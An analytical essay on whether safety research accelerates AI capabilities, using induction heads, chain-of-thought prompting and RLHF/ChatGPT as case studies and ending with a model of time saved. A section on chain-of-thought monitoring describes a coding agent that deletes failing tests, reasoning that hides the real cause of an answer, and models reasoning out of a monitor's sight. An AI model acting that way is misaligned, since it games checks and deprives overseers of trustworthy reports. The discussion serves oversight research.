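Most language models are Transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with every earlier one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, describes induction heads, parts of this mechanism that learn to continue repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later contains "Mrs" again, an induction head finds what followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Okafor" a more likely next word. Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads are major contributors to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task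 from the text it is given.

Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State-space models instead carry forward a running summary of the text, so their computation grows almost in proportion to its length. In 2022 they were still worse than Transformers at language, and the reason was unclear.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) gave small models two artificial tasks based on the work on induction heads. In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the other, it saw letter-number pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and had to give the number that belonged to a letter. Fu and colleagues chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that variants of them account for most in-context learning in Transformers.

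Existing state-space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across a text, and designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part keeps a short memory of recent tokens, and another holds on to information over the whole text. H3 multiplies their outputs with the current input to make the comparison. The table gives accuracy on the artificial tasks, in per cent, and perplexity on web text for models of about 125 million parameters. A perplexity of 20 means that the uncertainty about the next token is about the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

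| Model | Marker task | Pairs task | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | Not tested | Not tested | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | Not tested | Not tested | 19.6 |

Solving the artificial tasks went along with a real gain, from 24.0 to 21.0, which is good evidence that interpretability research helped someone design a better architecture. But the contribution looks smaller in the last two rows, where both designs have two ordinary attention layers and H3's lead shrinks to 0.2. Fu and colleagues scaled up this hybrid version of H3 to 2.7 billion parameters. They also credit an older technique, linear attention, as an inspiration for the H3 layer, and part of their speed came from a new algorithm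 for running the layer on chips, which did not draw on induction heads.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They reused the recall and induction tasks, which they call "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks", and made them harder, for instance by enlarging the vocabulary. The tasks helped them identify the properties of attention that a more efficient replacement would need. They also cited Olsson and colleagues as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do, which was a reason to look for a replacement. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20 per cent less training compute, and on texts of 64,000 tokens its operator ran 100 times faster than an optimised version of attention.

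Neither design displaced attention. DeepSeek-V4 handles texts of up to a million tokens, which is the problem H3 and Hyena were meant to solve. Yet its layers use variants of attention that compress or select earlier tokens, and none use H3 or Hyena operators. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions a "state-space model" only as an analogy for how the system stores recent tokens in memory, so a keyword search for the phrase could mislead.

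Later architectures did build on H3. Tri Dao, who co-wrote the H3 paper, and Albert Gu published the state-space architecture Mamba in December 2023. Its basic block simplifies H3's, and Gu and Dao too tested their model on an induction task. AI21 Labs later combined Mamba layers with attention in its Jamba models. The induction-head work therefore had a traceable influence on capabilities, though its contribution to these architectures was a diagnostic test, and the most visible long-context models mostly reduce the computation attention requires in other ways. The case gives some support to both sides of the disagreement over whether to publish interpretability findings.

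### Nobody seems to have counted

These are two case histories, and others might look different. It would help to know how often capabilities papers in general cite safety papers, and for what, but apparently no one has published a measurement of this.

Existing studies don't trace who adopted a technique. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that research activity in the field had grown significantly since 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports similar growth and analyses which terms appear together in titles and abstracts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) comes closest to measuring how techniques spread, because it maps links between safety and ethics authors, but it doesn't cover capabilities research. In its data, 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors were connected within five links, compared with 16.9 per cent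 of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author.

A similar study of safety and capabilities would first need a way to tell the two kinds of paper apart. *Mind the Gap!* used a language model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts. That method would probably put *Let's Verify Step by Step* under capabilities, because its abstract is about solving mathematics problems and the discussion of alignment comes near the end. Sorting by author would be no easier, since Yoshua Bengio, who went on to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, is an author of the Hyena paper. For a single technique, a researcher can avoid the problem by taking a random sample of a hundred or so citing papers, reading the passages that contain the citation and sorting them by hand. Two people should do this separately, and at least one of them should have had no part in the original work.

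## Judging whether others would have found it: chain-of-thought prompting

Developers who adopt a technique might have been about to invent it themselves. The difference a researcher's work makes, or its counterfactual impact, depends on how soon someone else would have produced the same technique. Chain-of-thought prompting is a good case to practise on because several groups arrived at it within two years and left dated records.

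In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets a language model to write out its reasoning before its answer. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps of a long sum lets it do more computation than answering at once, and use each step to work out the next. *NN Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, uses a toy model to show why reliable steps matter. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake spoils the result, it solves a problem of n steps with probability pⁿ. For five steps, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the success rate from 59 to 95 per cent. Gwern suggests that getting the same gain from size alone might take a model more than ten times as large.

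### The players who found it first

Gwern dates the discovery to July 2020, two months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, and credits players of AI Dungeon and early users of OpenAI's API. The game had begun to offer GPT-3, which failed at simple multiplication when players asked it directly. Players found that they could get the answer by inventing a character who worked through the problem in conversation. In a 2026 article for *The Atlantic*, Alex Reisner credits gamers on the message board 4chan.

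In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, Zachary Robertson (2020) used the game to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. One conversation picked out the first number, and another kept the running total. Robertson called the idea "un-original" and thought any patient person could reproduce the results in an hour. It wasn't quite that easy, since Robertson had nearly quit several times and a reader who pasted in the opening question got a muddled reply. The post's terms "factoring" and "amplification" also appear in an alignment proposal by Christiano, in which copies of a model divide up a question, so safety research may have influenced even this post.

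Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, turned such experiments, including Robertson's, into general advice. They wanted to evaluate models properly and get more useful work out of them. One of their prompts, published in February 2021, was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They also advised users to stop the model from giving its answer early, because any reasoning after that would only justify it. But they didn't measure how much the prompt helped, and GPT-3 got their own arithmetic example wrong. Asked for f(f(3)), where f(x) is x times x, it set out its steps neatly but answered 27 instead of 81.

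### The papers that made it famous

Most researchers learned of the idea from later papers. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) had models write their calculations on a "scratchpad". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put a few examples with written reasoning in the prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with "Let's think step by step".

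| | Scratchpads | Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2021 | January 2022 | May 2022 |
| Aim | Long calculations and running programs step by step | Better reasoning without costly training on written solutions | Reasoning without any examples |
| Test | Evaluating polynomials | School maths problems | Arithmetic word problems |
| Model | A Google language model, given examples only | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | text-davinci-002 |
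| Score without the technique, per cent | 8.8 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| Score with it, per cent | 20.1 | 58.1 | 78.7 |

None of these papers was a safety project. The researchers wanted models to calculate and reason better, and measured whether they did. Wei, Wang and colleagues noted that the written steps offer "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but presented this as useful for finding mistakes.

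The discoveries weren't entirely separate, either. The first two papers came largely from Google and share an author, Maarten Bosma. Kojima and colleagues knew the work of both Wei's group and Reynolds and McDonell. They also tested the sentence from February 2021, which scored 72.2 per cent on their arithmetic problems, so a prompt published 15 months earlier gave nearly all of the gain. But they tested it on the fine-tuned text-davinci-002, and the GPT-3 of 2020 improved much less when prompted to think step by step.

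Anyone who counts rediscoveries should therefore check whether the people involved had read each other's work or worked together. In this case, that leaves perhaps three independent origins: the players, the Google teams, and an older line of research that trained models on written solutions to maths problems. That is still good evidence that the idea did not depend on any one person.

### What the delay shows

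About 18 months passed between the players' discovery and the paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues. Conjecture, a London company that worked on alignment, argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that this gap "drastically slowed down progress". The company wrote that once the idea was public, laboratories trained models to reason this way and made them significantly more capable.

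Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, asked why they believed the slowdown was drastic. They answered that several sources had told them people kept the idea from spreading, that Google had used it with PaLM, and that more impressive models attract investment earlier. Their answer is some evidence that the idea was obscure and valuable, but it doesn't show how long anything was delayed.

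Another participant thought the delay had almost no effect on timelines. They said that the prompts became popular when models became good enough to benefit from them, that people at the laboratories had discussed the idea many times, and that anyone who wanted a model to do maths would try it. Gwern's history supports part of this account, since the trick seemed to work only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters, and few developers had a model that large in 2020. The wrong answer of 27 is also consistent with this account.

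The same participant doubted that training models to write out their reasoning had brought any significant gain, and pointed out that ChatGPT didn't depend on it. This doubt became much less plausible after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 and other developers soon followed.

The reply still looks roughly right about the delay. After the famous paper, developers took another 32 months to reach o1, even though everyone in the field knew the idea by then. Something else must have held them back, such as weaker base models or unreliable training methods. Wider publicity in July 2020 might have brought reasoning models forward by as much as 18 months, the whole period of obscurity, but the real figure is probably much smaller.

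Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, instead concludes from the gap that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release, because people discovered long after GPT-3's release that it could do much more than they had thought. The problem is worse in one respect, because players had found the ability within two months and most of the people who might have evaluated it took no notice.

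### Keeping quiet about it

In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies how language models behave, knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream. He believes Janus avoided publicising it widely for fear of speeding up capabilities, and he admires this as a sacrifice of prestige.

The report is second-hand, and the word "widely" matters because Janus did describe the idea publicly. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* refers readers to a post in which Janus explains many ways of prompting a model. That post was online by November 2021 and includes a section on getting a model to reason in steps. Gwern had also highlighted the discovery, and says that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it a great deal. Janus's restraint therefore meant one fewer promoter for an idea that was already public, and it can account for only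 a small part of the 18 months.

A member of ACS, a research group in Prague that studies the alignment of complex systems, described a similar decision in the discussion under Ngo's essay. At a retreat in early 2023, the group talked about language models' need for something like pen and paper, and about software that would make them better agents. Its members saw these as easy ways to advance capabilities and wrote nothing about them. The group got no credit for this and had trouble raising money and keeping people. By the time of the retreat, the scratchpad paper had been out for more than a year. By staying silent, the group could have delayed its more specific ideas, if it had any that others lacked, but not the basic idea of giving models something like pen and paper.

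### From a prompt to a training method

Users had to ask for written reasoning until developers trained models to produce it unasked. One early method, from Zelikman's group, has the model write many solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer, and trains the model on them. Gwern writes that by 2023 training on this kind of generated reasoning was standard and had brought large gains. Reinforcement learning went further. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, explains that models rewarded for checkable answers learned by themselves to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches.

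DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best evidence that models can learn step-by-step reasoning from rewards alone, in which case perhaps nobody needed the prompting papers. It had no human-written reasoning to imitate during its reinforcement learning. But its base model had been pretrained on plenty of step-by-step solutions, and DeepSeek instructed it to reason in a marked space before answering. The developers had to know that leaving room for reasoning was worthwhile, and the prompting papers had made that common knowledge.

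The eventual gains were far larger than those in the table. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Someone who judged the prompt in 2021 by how much it improved results on school arithmetic would have missed most of its effect on capabilities.

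### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

They would also have missed the main safety use. A person or a second model can read the chain of thought and look for signs of trouble. If a coding agent can't fix a program and writes that it will delete the failing test instead, a monitor can stop it before it acts.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works better with some models than others. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the reasoning an ordinary model writes when prompted is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output, which limits how far anyone can trust it. A model trained to reason can use the text as working memory, so what it writes is more likely to contribute to the answer.

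Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning can mislead and is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". For example, a model might pick an answer because the user hinted at it, then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. A monitor may still catch many cases of misbehavior, since it needs only some sign of trouble, not a full explanation.

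OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gives a reason for some confidence in monitoring. If a model has trouble shaping its written reasoning, it will probably also have trouble hiding a plan from whoever reads it. OpenAI still treats monitoring as one of several safeguards, along with safety training, behavioural tests and reviews of the code that agents write.

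Developers can also spoil the evidence by accident. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to such rewards in about 8 per cent of training episodes. This was at least the company's second independent incident of this kind.

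Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its thinking outside the usual written sequence, where a monitor can't read it.

This complicates the counterfactual question, because a researcher should ask both how soon others would have found the technique and what they might have developed instead. Without the prompting papers, developers might have found written reasoning a few months later, or they might have turned earlier to methods that produce no readable reasoning. In the second case, the papers could have made AI both more capable and easier to monitor. Nobody has good evidence on which was more likely.

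### Signs that a discovery is near anyway

The best sign that others would have found a technique is that independent groups were working on it in parallel. A researcher should search forums and product notes as well as papers, since in 2020 a literature search would have turned up almost nothing on prompting models to reason in steps. Another sign is that the technique takes few resources to discover. The players needed only access to GPT-3 and some patience, not a training run or a laboratory, so thousands of people could have stumbled on the trick.

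Commercial demand is a less reliable sign that others would have found the technique. Every company with a language model wanted it to do arithmetic, but demand doesn't guarantee that anyone is working on the right idea. Steiner gives the example of RLHF, which turned out to be very lucrative, yet Christiano worked on it for alignment before profit-seeking researchers did. Conjecture adds that few people do cutting-edge machine-learning research, and that an idea that seems obvious to one of them may not have occurred to the others.

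The medical-chatbot team would find plenty of similar work by others, and hospitals would pay for the result. Someone else may well find the method within months if it is a new sentence in the prompt, but if it needs 50,000 answers checked by doctors, the team could be far ahead even though many people want the same thing.

The size of the AI field is a poor guide to whether others would have found a technique, because far fewer people work on any given problem. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner starts from rough figures of 300,000 people working on AI and 300 on alignment, which make any one alignment researcher look negligible. But the 2022 ICML conference had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of that sub-field. Many of those papers were about quick fixes for present-day applications,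 while an alignment researcher would want the kind of robustness that matters for superintelligent AI. Steiner guesses that this reduces the effective crowd to about 10.

The difference between 50 and 10 matters. If ten equally productive groups would need 18 months to reach a result, nine would need 20, so the tenth group saves two months. With 50 groups, each one saves only about 11 days. Real groups don't divide work so neatly, and Steiner's 10 is a guess about one topic.

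Counting papers makes most sense for research that needs specialist skill and expensive experiments. For a technique that is easy to try, it can badly undercount the people who might find it, as it would have with the players of AI Dungeon. In that case, a researcher should count the people who have the necessary equipment and a reason to try.

Researchers could also learn how far ahead of the field they usually are. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, one reader suggested publishing a hash of each withheld idea. A hash is a short code computed from a text that doesn't reveal the text but can later prove it existed. When someone else publishes the idea, the researcher can reveal the original and see how many months the field took. Another reader objected that proving the early version was any good takes a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments. A third thought that having an idea is only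 a small part of making an advance. Both objections count against claiming credit in public, but a dated private note takes five minutes to write, and after a few years such notes would be a better guide than memory to how far ahead a researcher usually is.

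## Estimating how much sooner AI progress came: RLHF and ChatGPT

Finding a minor improvement a year before others would have might bring dangerous AI forward by only a day. The most detailed attempt to estimate this effect concerns RLHF, which OpenAI's alignment researchers developed and the company later used to train ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, guesses that he brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, thinks the release of ChatGPT brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and that RLHF accounts for at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

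### From toy environments to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about training AI on human evaluations in 2015. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human feedback was too expensive for the approach to be practical. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered having a program supply the feedback, just to show that a model could learn from a practical amount of it. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that human feedback would be more compelling. The first agents learned simple behaviours in toy environments. The experiment worked surprisingly well, and the team published it that year.

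Applying RLHF to language models took longer. In mid-2017 the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype with an older kind of network than the Transformer, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018, which completed its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the effort to apply it, which produced InstructGPT.

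ChatGPT came more directly from another project, WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web. John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on it by 2021. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, recalls in *What just happened?* that Schulman gave reasons to see WebGPT as alignment work, roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project.

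In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said that people who ask a question usually want to ask another, so the next version had to hold a conversation. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022. They came to emphasize browsing less because the model already knew so much. A researcher close to the team described the result to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

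OpenAI might easily have released something other than ChatGPT first. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and Schulman says that people at the company "forgot about chat for a little while" once they saw how good it was at following instructions. But GPT-4 still made things up and sometimes gave unhinged answers, so it wasn't ready for the public. The team went back to the chatbot and trained it on the instruction data as well as the conversations, and OpenAI released it as ChatGPT in November.

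DeepMind followed a similar path. According to Ngo, its leaders had expected AI to need a body, at least a simulated one, and paid little attention to GPT-2 until Irving arrived and argued for large language models. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which DeepMind announced two months before ChatGPT came out. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, hadn't expected such a simple method to work. He later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

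### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well and that cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. Habryka was baffled because he thought that "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF".

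Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was also a much better base model than GPT-3, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, and that far more people could easily try it. Most of them hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so ChatGPT came as a shock. He expected that a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Early users disagreed about this. One thought a chatbot made with imitation learning and clever prompting would have impressed a journalist or investor just as much. Another, who had gotten poor results from small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. These impressions can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the conversational training, because ChatGPT had both.

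Test scores support Christiano. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) found that text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning, was about as good as text-davinci-002 on most language-understanding tasks and worse on two. But one participant in the discussion objected that average accuracy on non-adversarial test questions may be a poor predictor of how much a product will earn once hostile users have access to it.

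Habryka thought Microsoft had accidentally run the relevant experiment with Sydney. He believed the company had used the next best method after RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". He offered to bet that Sydney would still make far worse errors than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone. Ngo cites Sydney for the same purpose in *What just happened?*.

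However, Sydney is weak evidence. The claim that Microsoft didn't use RLHF rested on a guess by Gwern. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, because it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. Any of these differences might explain its behaviour.

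Ngo also cites InstructGPT's best-known result, but he takes the large model that lost to have had supervised training, when it was plain GPT-3.

Schulman's account is more useful because he led the creation of ChatGPT. When Patel asked whether outsiders could have made it with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, Schulman said that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have made "something decently close". He thought one round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, and that they would have needed several rounds of editing the model's own answers and training it on the results, which he said "looks a bit more like RL".

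Christiano was probably right that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm. But the replacement Schulman describes also relies on people repeatedly correcting the model's output, so it differs noticeably from plain imitation. Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF therefore depends on whether the definition of RLHF is broad enough to include that process.

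### Whether others would have built it

Even if RLHF was essential, the time saved depends on when others would have used it. Christiano argued that OpenAI's alignment team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and that others would have taken it up once it was. His main example was Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who he thought would have turned to language models after GPT-3 even without the earlier RLHF work. This fits what Schulman told Patel, which was that GPT-2 hadn't entirely convinced him and that he and his team changed direction after GPT-3.

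Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman was also motivated by safety. He thought Schulman might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Habryka's better argument was that between OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 in May 2020 and its release of ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, whose staff came in large part from OpenAI. The gap was two and a half years, but Habryka said one and a half, which understates his case. He overlooked Sparrow, but Irving, who led that work, had also led OpenAI's first work on RLHF for language models, so Sparrow isn't an independent discovery either.

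Google's Meena and LaMDA, which Schulman mentions, are better evidence that other companies already had their own interest in chatbots. Both were good at conversation but better suited to playing a character than to helping someone with code. Any of these companies might have looked for a way to make a chatbot more useful. That makes a very long delay less likely, but it doesn't show that they would have found RLHF within months.

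Ngo argues that the people most likely to build ChatGPT if OpenAI didn't were also alignment researchers, who likewise justified their work by saying that someone else would do it. Anthropic had already built Claude and chose not to release it before ChatGPT. Each team could truthfully say that another was close behind, even if together they were well ahead of everyone else.

Habryka also complained that RLHF's defenders had changed their story. He remembered them arguing, before ChatGPT, that the work mattered because it probably wouldn't happen without them. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undone and that he valued having it earlier. When another critic said that inevitable work must have no net effect, Christiano answered that making things happen sooner is the main effect of most science and engineering. That is a good answer, but it applies to harms as well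 as benefits. A researcher who says a technique gave safety a two-year head start has to use the same two years when estimating how much it sped up capabilities.

### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Habryka first compared the effect of ChatGPT to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought this far too high until Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion is 2 to 5 per cent of that total, and Christiano said he could probably agree to that.

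Habryka had also checked his $10 billion figure another way. He guessed that total investment varies by about half from year to year, and that the success or failure of products explains about half of that variation. By that estimate, products account for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's share would have to be 8 to 20 per cent, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

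Christiano had objected earlier that if every important event got credit on this scale, the effects would add up to far more than the total investment. But the effects don't have to add up to the total. If two people found a company and neither would have done it alone, each is responsible for the whole company. Independent causes can also partly cancel out. If a hundred of them each moved investment up or down by $10 billion, the total would typically move by only about $100 billion. Large estimates still need evidence, but the existence of many other causes doesn't refute them.

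Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2 to 5 per cent would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If progress speeds up in proportion to investment, a year with 2 per cent more investment saves about one week, and a year with 5 per cent more saves about two and a half. Christiano's figure of less than a week implies that extra investment speeds up progress by less than this, which is plausible if companies can't quickly find enough chips and skilled people.

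Habryka expected AI progress to come 8 to 16 weeks sooner. He thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as important as an average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying the rough calculation by three to five gives about 3 to 12 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which raises the average further. Christiano and Habryka therefore disagreed more about how much the money would speed up progress than about the amount of money.

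Total AI investment is also uncertain. One participant calculated that a technology company spending $50 billion a year on AI would need about 55,000 people, if it paid each of them $300,000 and spent twice that on equipment. This seemed too many, since the largest companies employed 100,000 to 200,000 people in all. The participant guessed that the major companies together would spend about $50 billion in 2023. Ten billion dollars would be a fifth of that and, by the same proportional rule, would save almost nine weeks. Christiano's percentage is therefore small in large part because Habryka defined AI investment broadly.

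All these figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF accounts for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, as Habryka thought, his estimate for RLHF alone is at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano would give RLHF a much smaller share, because he thought a chatbot trained only on good conversations would have caused almost as much excitement.

### Christiano's few days

In a footnote he added long after publishing his essay, Christiano estimated how much his work on RLHF and early language-model training from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI. He guessed that this work put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10. He estimated that it sped up progress by "a few tenths of a percent" and saved a few days, and called these wild guesses.

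The arithmetic is correct, since four years is 1,461 days and 0.3 per cent of that is 4.4 days. At 0.2 per cent it would be about three days, and at 0.5 per cent about seven. But the result is only as reliable as the percentage, and Christiano doesn't explain how he chose it.

The years that the percentage covers also matter. A speed-up of 0.3 per cent during 2017 to 2020 leaves out any later effects of the work, and ChatGPT came out almost two years after Christiano left. If the few days are meant to include his share of ChatGPT's effect, they fit his estimate of 1 to 4 weeks for the release only if his work was responsible for a modest part of it. Four days would be more than half of the effect at the low end of that range and a seventh of it at the high end.

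Christiano made a broader estimate in the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. He conservatively guessed that 1 to 10 per cent of AI researchers work on existential safety. He also guessed that if they choose projects without worrying about capabilities, they speed up capabilities about a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. Together they would then speed up progress by 0.1 to 1 per cent, or between nine hours and four days for each year of work.

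According to his footnote, Christiano alone sped up AI about as much as the whole safety field did under this estimate. The two guesses aren't strictly contradictory, since his included training language models, which he considers a more serious downside than RLHF. But they show why an average for the field is a poor guide to any one project. Most safety papers probably speed up capabilities very little, while a few may account for most of the effect. Christiano also noted that where he used 10 per cent, others in the safety community seem to use a figure closer to 100 per cent, and up to ten times that for good alignment work.

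### A model of the time saved

A researcher can make the same kind of estimate for another technique from r, the fraction by which the technique raises the pace of AI progress, and D, the number of months before someone else would have introduced it.

It helps to measure progress in "ordinary months", meaning the progress the field would make in a month without the technique. Over D months, the field makes D ordinary months of progress without the technique and D × (1 + r) with it, so the technique gives a lead of D × r ordinary months. After that the field would have had the technique anyway, and it covers 1 + r ordinary months in every calendar month. The lead in calendar time is therefore a little smaller:

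time saved = D × r / (1 + r)

Suppose a technique speeds up progress by 10 per cent and would otherwise have come 12 months later. Over those 12 months, it adds as much progress as 1.2 months at the old rate. The time saved is how long that extra progress would take at the faster rate, which is 1.2 / 1.1, or about 1.1 months. The table gives the time saved, in days, for other values.

| Months until others would have had it | 1 per cent faster | 10 per cent faster | 50 per cent faster |
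|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| 12 | 4 | 33 | 122 |
| 24 | 7 | 66 | 243 |

In this model, the time saved can't exceed D, however powerful the technique is. If others would have developed the technique three months later, it can't bring a milestone forward by more than three months.

D should include only the time when the technique would have been useful. OpenAI had RLHF in 2017 but had no language model good enough for RLHF to make much commercial difference. If other developers would have introduced it in 2021, when they might have had good enough models for a year, D is one year rather than four.

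The formula also assumes that the milestone is further away than D. If it is closer, the formula should use the number of months left until the milestone instead of D. This matters more now than it did in 2017. Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that AI might fully automate AI research in anything from several months to several years. Suppose the milestone is 12 months away. A technique that others would not have found for three years, and that speeds up progress by 10 per cent, then saves about 1.1 months instead of 3.3.

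Applying the model to ChatGPT makes the disagreement clearer. Christiano thought the public would have learned how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. To save 1 to 4 weeks in that time, ChatGPT would have had to speed up progress by 7 to 36 per cent. If progress rose in proportion to investment, the 2 to 5 per cent of extra investment would save only two to five days. Christiano's own estimate therefore looks too high if GPT-4 really would have had the same effect.

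Habryka's estimate doesn't fit a delay of 15 weeks, since 16 weeks is longer than the delay and even 8 would require progress to more than double in speed. If nobody else would have released a comparable chatbot for two years, a speed-up of 8 to 18 per cent would be enough. Much of the gap between the two estimates could therefore depend on who else would have released a chatbot and when, although Habryka was also thinking of a race that might outlast any such delay.

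A hypothetical example illustrates Ngo's point about several teams relying on one another. Suppose three safety-minded teams are on course to introduce a technique three months apart, and nobody else would introduce it until two years after the first team. The technique speeds up progress by 10 per cent. If only the first team holds back, the milestone arrives 8 days later. If only the second or third team holds back, nothing changes. If all three hold back, the milestone arrives 66 days later. Each team could correctly conclude that its own choice hardly matters, even though together they bring the milestone forward by more than two months. Conjecture warned in its 2023 essay that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, the small accelerations would quickly add up.

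### Whether early gains compound

Conjecture gave a further reason to distrust small estimates in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that progress looks exponential until a research direction runs out, so a small gain early on can have much larger consequences later. In its graph of two rising curves, the one that received a small boost reached the first lethal AI much sooner.

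Rohin Shah replied that the boost in the graph was worth between a third and a half of all the time left before catastrophe, so it wasn't small. He also argued that if capabilities grow exponentially, compounding makes no difference to the date, so the time a gain saves is just how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain.

Suppose capabilities stand at 100 and double every 12 months. A discovery raises them overnight to 110, which would otherwise have taken about 1.65 months. Four years later, capabilities stand at 1,760 instead of 1,600. The gap has grown from 10 points to 160, which is the compounding Conjecture had in mind. But the field still reaches every later level 1.65 months early, because by then growing from 1,600 to 1,760 takes only 1.65 months.

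The same reasoning works for many other kinds of growth. Let C be the level of capabilities, and suppose that the pace of progress depends only on that level:

dC/dt = g(C)

Here g can be any rule that keeps capabilities rising. A one-off gain lifts them from C₀ to C₁. Without it, the field would have taken a time T, the integral of 1/g(C) from C₀ to C₁, to reach C₁. Since the pace depends only on the level, progress from C₁ onwards follows the same course with or without the gain, but starts T earlier with it. Every later milestone therefore also comes exactly T earlier.

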